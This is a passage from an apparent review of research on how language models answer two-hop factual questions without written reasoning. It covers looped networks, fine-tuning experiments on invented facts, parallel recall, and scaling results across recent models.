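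The problem must then lie in the upper layers. For the prompt "the mother of Stevie Wonder", the lower layers retrieve Lula and the upper layers only have to turn that result into an output, so the upper layers aren't trained to retrieve Lula from Stevie Wonder. To check this, the researchers tried to predict the final hidden state from the layer 5 state with a single matrix. This worked almost perfectly for single facts but much less well for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still had to do a lookup.

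### Running the same layers twice

The proposed remedy is a looped network, which runs the same layers more than once. This one had four layers and passed its hidden states through them twice. The second pass can use any fact the first pass can, so the model doesn't need a separate copy of the facts about Lula in its upper layers.

The second pass has to be able to use the bridge entity in the form the first pass produces. Looped training makes this possible. In the standard model, the state for a bridge entity that the model had worked out had a cosine similarity of about 0 with the state for the same entity when the prompt named it. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81. Shi achieved a similar result by training a description's hidden state to match the state after reading a name.

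The remedy also worked on real facts in ordinary sentences, though less completely. When the second fact was unpractised, looped models of two designs correctly answered 74 and 79 percent of questions if the first fact was practised, and 62 and 66 percent if it wasn't.

Zhang and Chen (2026) ran a stricter test in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* and got a less favourable result. They asked questions whose bridge entity appeared in no two-hop training example, and both a standard model and a looped model answered almost none of them. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. In the first, the researchers held back only about one fact for each of 2,000 entities, so a typical entity still served as the bridge in more than a hundred training questions.

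Zhang and Chen did better with looped models that pass the bridge entity to the second loop as a token embedding, the vector a model uses for a word in its input. Two of their three versions answered these questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the answer. When they were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then declined. The decline came from the second hop, even though the model could still recall both facts.

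With enough training examples, models can learn to answer two-hop questions without any special design. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained small GPT-2 models on half of the 40,000 possible two-hop questions in an invented world. The models answered 99.9 percent of the questions they hadn't seen. Three-hop questions took about ten times as many examples, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. Most of this increase came from the number of ways to combine relations. When the first two relations of a four-hop question never varied, the original number of examples was enough.

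The practice account fits the differences between question types reasonably well. A large model's training text might often describe a country and then give a fact about it, but seldom describe a year and then name that year's Nobel laureate. But ordinary text doesn't divide cleanly into practised and unpractised facts, and these studies didn't measure how much practice each type gets in a real training corpus.

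### New facts in large models

Experiments on larger models suggest the same thing. In *Lessons from studying two-hop latent reasoning*, researchers trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training also included the two-hop question. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings.

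The models learned the facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance on questions about the 243 pairs. In the two models where a closer check was possible, the right answer was about as improbable as an answer taken from another question. This is much stronger evidence of failure than low accuracy alone, because even a weak tendency towards the right city should have raised its probability.

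The results changed when only the first fact was new. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B that, for example, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked who created that language. The model recalled over 99 percent of the new facts and about 65 percent of the real ones. It answered about 20 percent of the two-hop questions correctly, and no shortcut could explain those answers because Nadia is fictional.

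The paper calls this contrast surprising and leaves it unexplained, but it matches the pattern in the small models. The facts about Hay's birthplace were new and had never been used as a second step in training. The facts about Scala came from the original training, where they may have been used that way. A fair test would reverse the order, with a real first fact and a new second one. Shi's test of a made-up relation about holiday destinations comes close. Accuracy on the second hop was only 10 percent until Shi inserted a better representation of the person.

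The model also performed above chance in two other arrangements. One put both invented facts in the same training document, which may have taught the model a direct link from Russ to Showing. The other put the facts in the prompt, among ten unrelated pairs, so the model didn't have to recall them.

The researchers also tried to train the first hop directly. They rewarded Llama 3 8B for giving the bridge entity a high logit lens probability at layer 10 at the end of the description, in effect training it for a high recall score. Two-hop accuracy didn't improve. But the model learned to do this only for the training questions, and its recall on new ones stayed close to chance, so the experiment can't show whether better recall would have helped.

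### Recalling the answer in parallel

The accounts so far assume that a model finds the bridge entity first and the answer second. Liu and colleagues question this order. They argue that early layers recall many facts at once, some at the last position of the prompt. If the answer, Lula, is already available there before the model has identified the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, steering towards "Stevie" may make little difference.

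Their main evidence comes from longer chains, because on two-hop questions the bridge entity still came first on average. TwoHopFact contains only two-hop prompts, so the four-hop results can't explain why steering fails on some of its question types.

Individual prompts do not always follow the average order. The table shows how often the answer became decodable strictly before the first bridge entity in Llama-3-8B, among questions where both could be decoded.

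| Chain length | Questions | Answer decodable first |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops | 258 | 37% |
| Three hops | 185 | 46% |
| Four hops | 116 | 70% |

The 37 percent figure is consistent with parallel recall on a minority of two-hop prompts, which could be concentrated in certain types. The figure may also be too high, because Patchscopes produces noisy text from early layers, and Liu and colleagues warn that this text can mention a common country or city by chance. An answer such as "Italy" would then seem to appear early more often than a bridge entity who is a little-known person.

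An early answer also needn't influence the output. To test this, Liu and colleagues replaced single hidden states with states from a run with noise added to the first entity. In GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model, changing early-layer states at the end of the prompt did more harm than changing them at the first entity. In Llama-3-8B, it did much less harm. Parallel recall may therefore matter more for weaker models and longer chains than for two-hop questions in a model like Llama-3-8B.

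### What recent models can do

Newer models do much better than older ones on two-hop questions without written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60 percent and Claude Opus 4 scored 31 percent when the question was followed by filler, the numbers from 1 to 300. Without filler, they scored 46 and 17 percent. On three-hop questions, they scored 34 and 7 percent with filler, and no model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

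Many of these questions have a number as their bridge entity. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. This question resembles the SOCRATES questions about years, on which GPT-4o scored 5.7 percent. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, but the improvement suggests that numbers and years can serve as bridge entities.

The choice of facts still matters, and it affects models differently. On a narrower set of questions about US states and chemical elements, Opus 4's score rose from 31 to 52 percent, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60 to 53 percent. If difficulty depended only on the type of question, both scores should have moved in the same direction, so what each model learned in training probably matters too.

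The gains have continued since. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without written reasoning. On a selection of problems that Sol handles badly, Astra does well on some and badly on others. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found a similar trend across 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other areas. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 correctly answers half of the questions that take a person about three minutes. For frontier models, that time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

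### Rising accuracy and model size

In LLaMA-2, the second-hop share did not rise with model size, and one suggested reason was a limit of current architectures or training. Rising accuracy across models released years apart makes a hard limit on two-hop recall unlikely. It doesn't show that size removed the obstacle, because those models also differ in their training data and methods.

Comparisons within one family of models show the effect of size more clearly, and the gains are small. On SOCRATES, GPT-4o scored 6.7 percentage points higher than GPT-4o mini on questions where both could recall the facts, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Yang, Sun and colleagues found that latent cases made up 15 percent of the classified prompts in LLaMA-2 7B and 19 percent in the 13B model. In a family of DeepSeek models, the share rose from 16 to 21 percent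 as the models grew more than twentyfold. These figures are consistent with the second hop improving only slowly with size.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models from scratch and tested them on a very simple two-hop question, which asks for a person's birth year by way of another person. Most models stayed close to random guessing. Only the largest standard models, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50 percent, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. General training may therefore only be starting to produce this ability at about the size of LLaMA-2 7B.

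Filler gives a standard language model more positions to work at but no more layers, so a bridge entity that first forms in layer 20 still can't reach layer 10 at a later position. If Gemini 3 Pro works this way, its 14-point gain from filler can't come from extra depth. The filler may instead give the model more chances to find the bridge entity early enough, or to look up the second fact once it has found the entity.

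Accuracy can also improve without any change in the second hop, because a model that identifies the singer more reliably will name his mother more often. First-hop recall improved with size in LLaMA-2, so better accuracy in a larger model could come entirely from that step. A stronger second hop may also not raise the share, because it counts only the sign of each effect.
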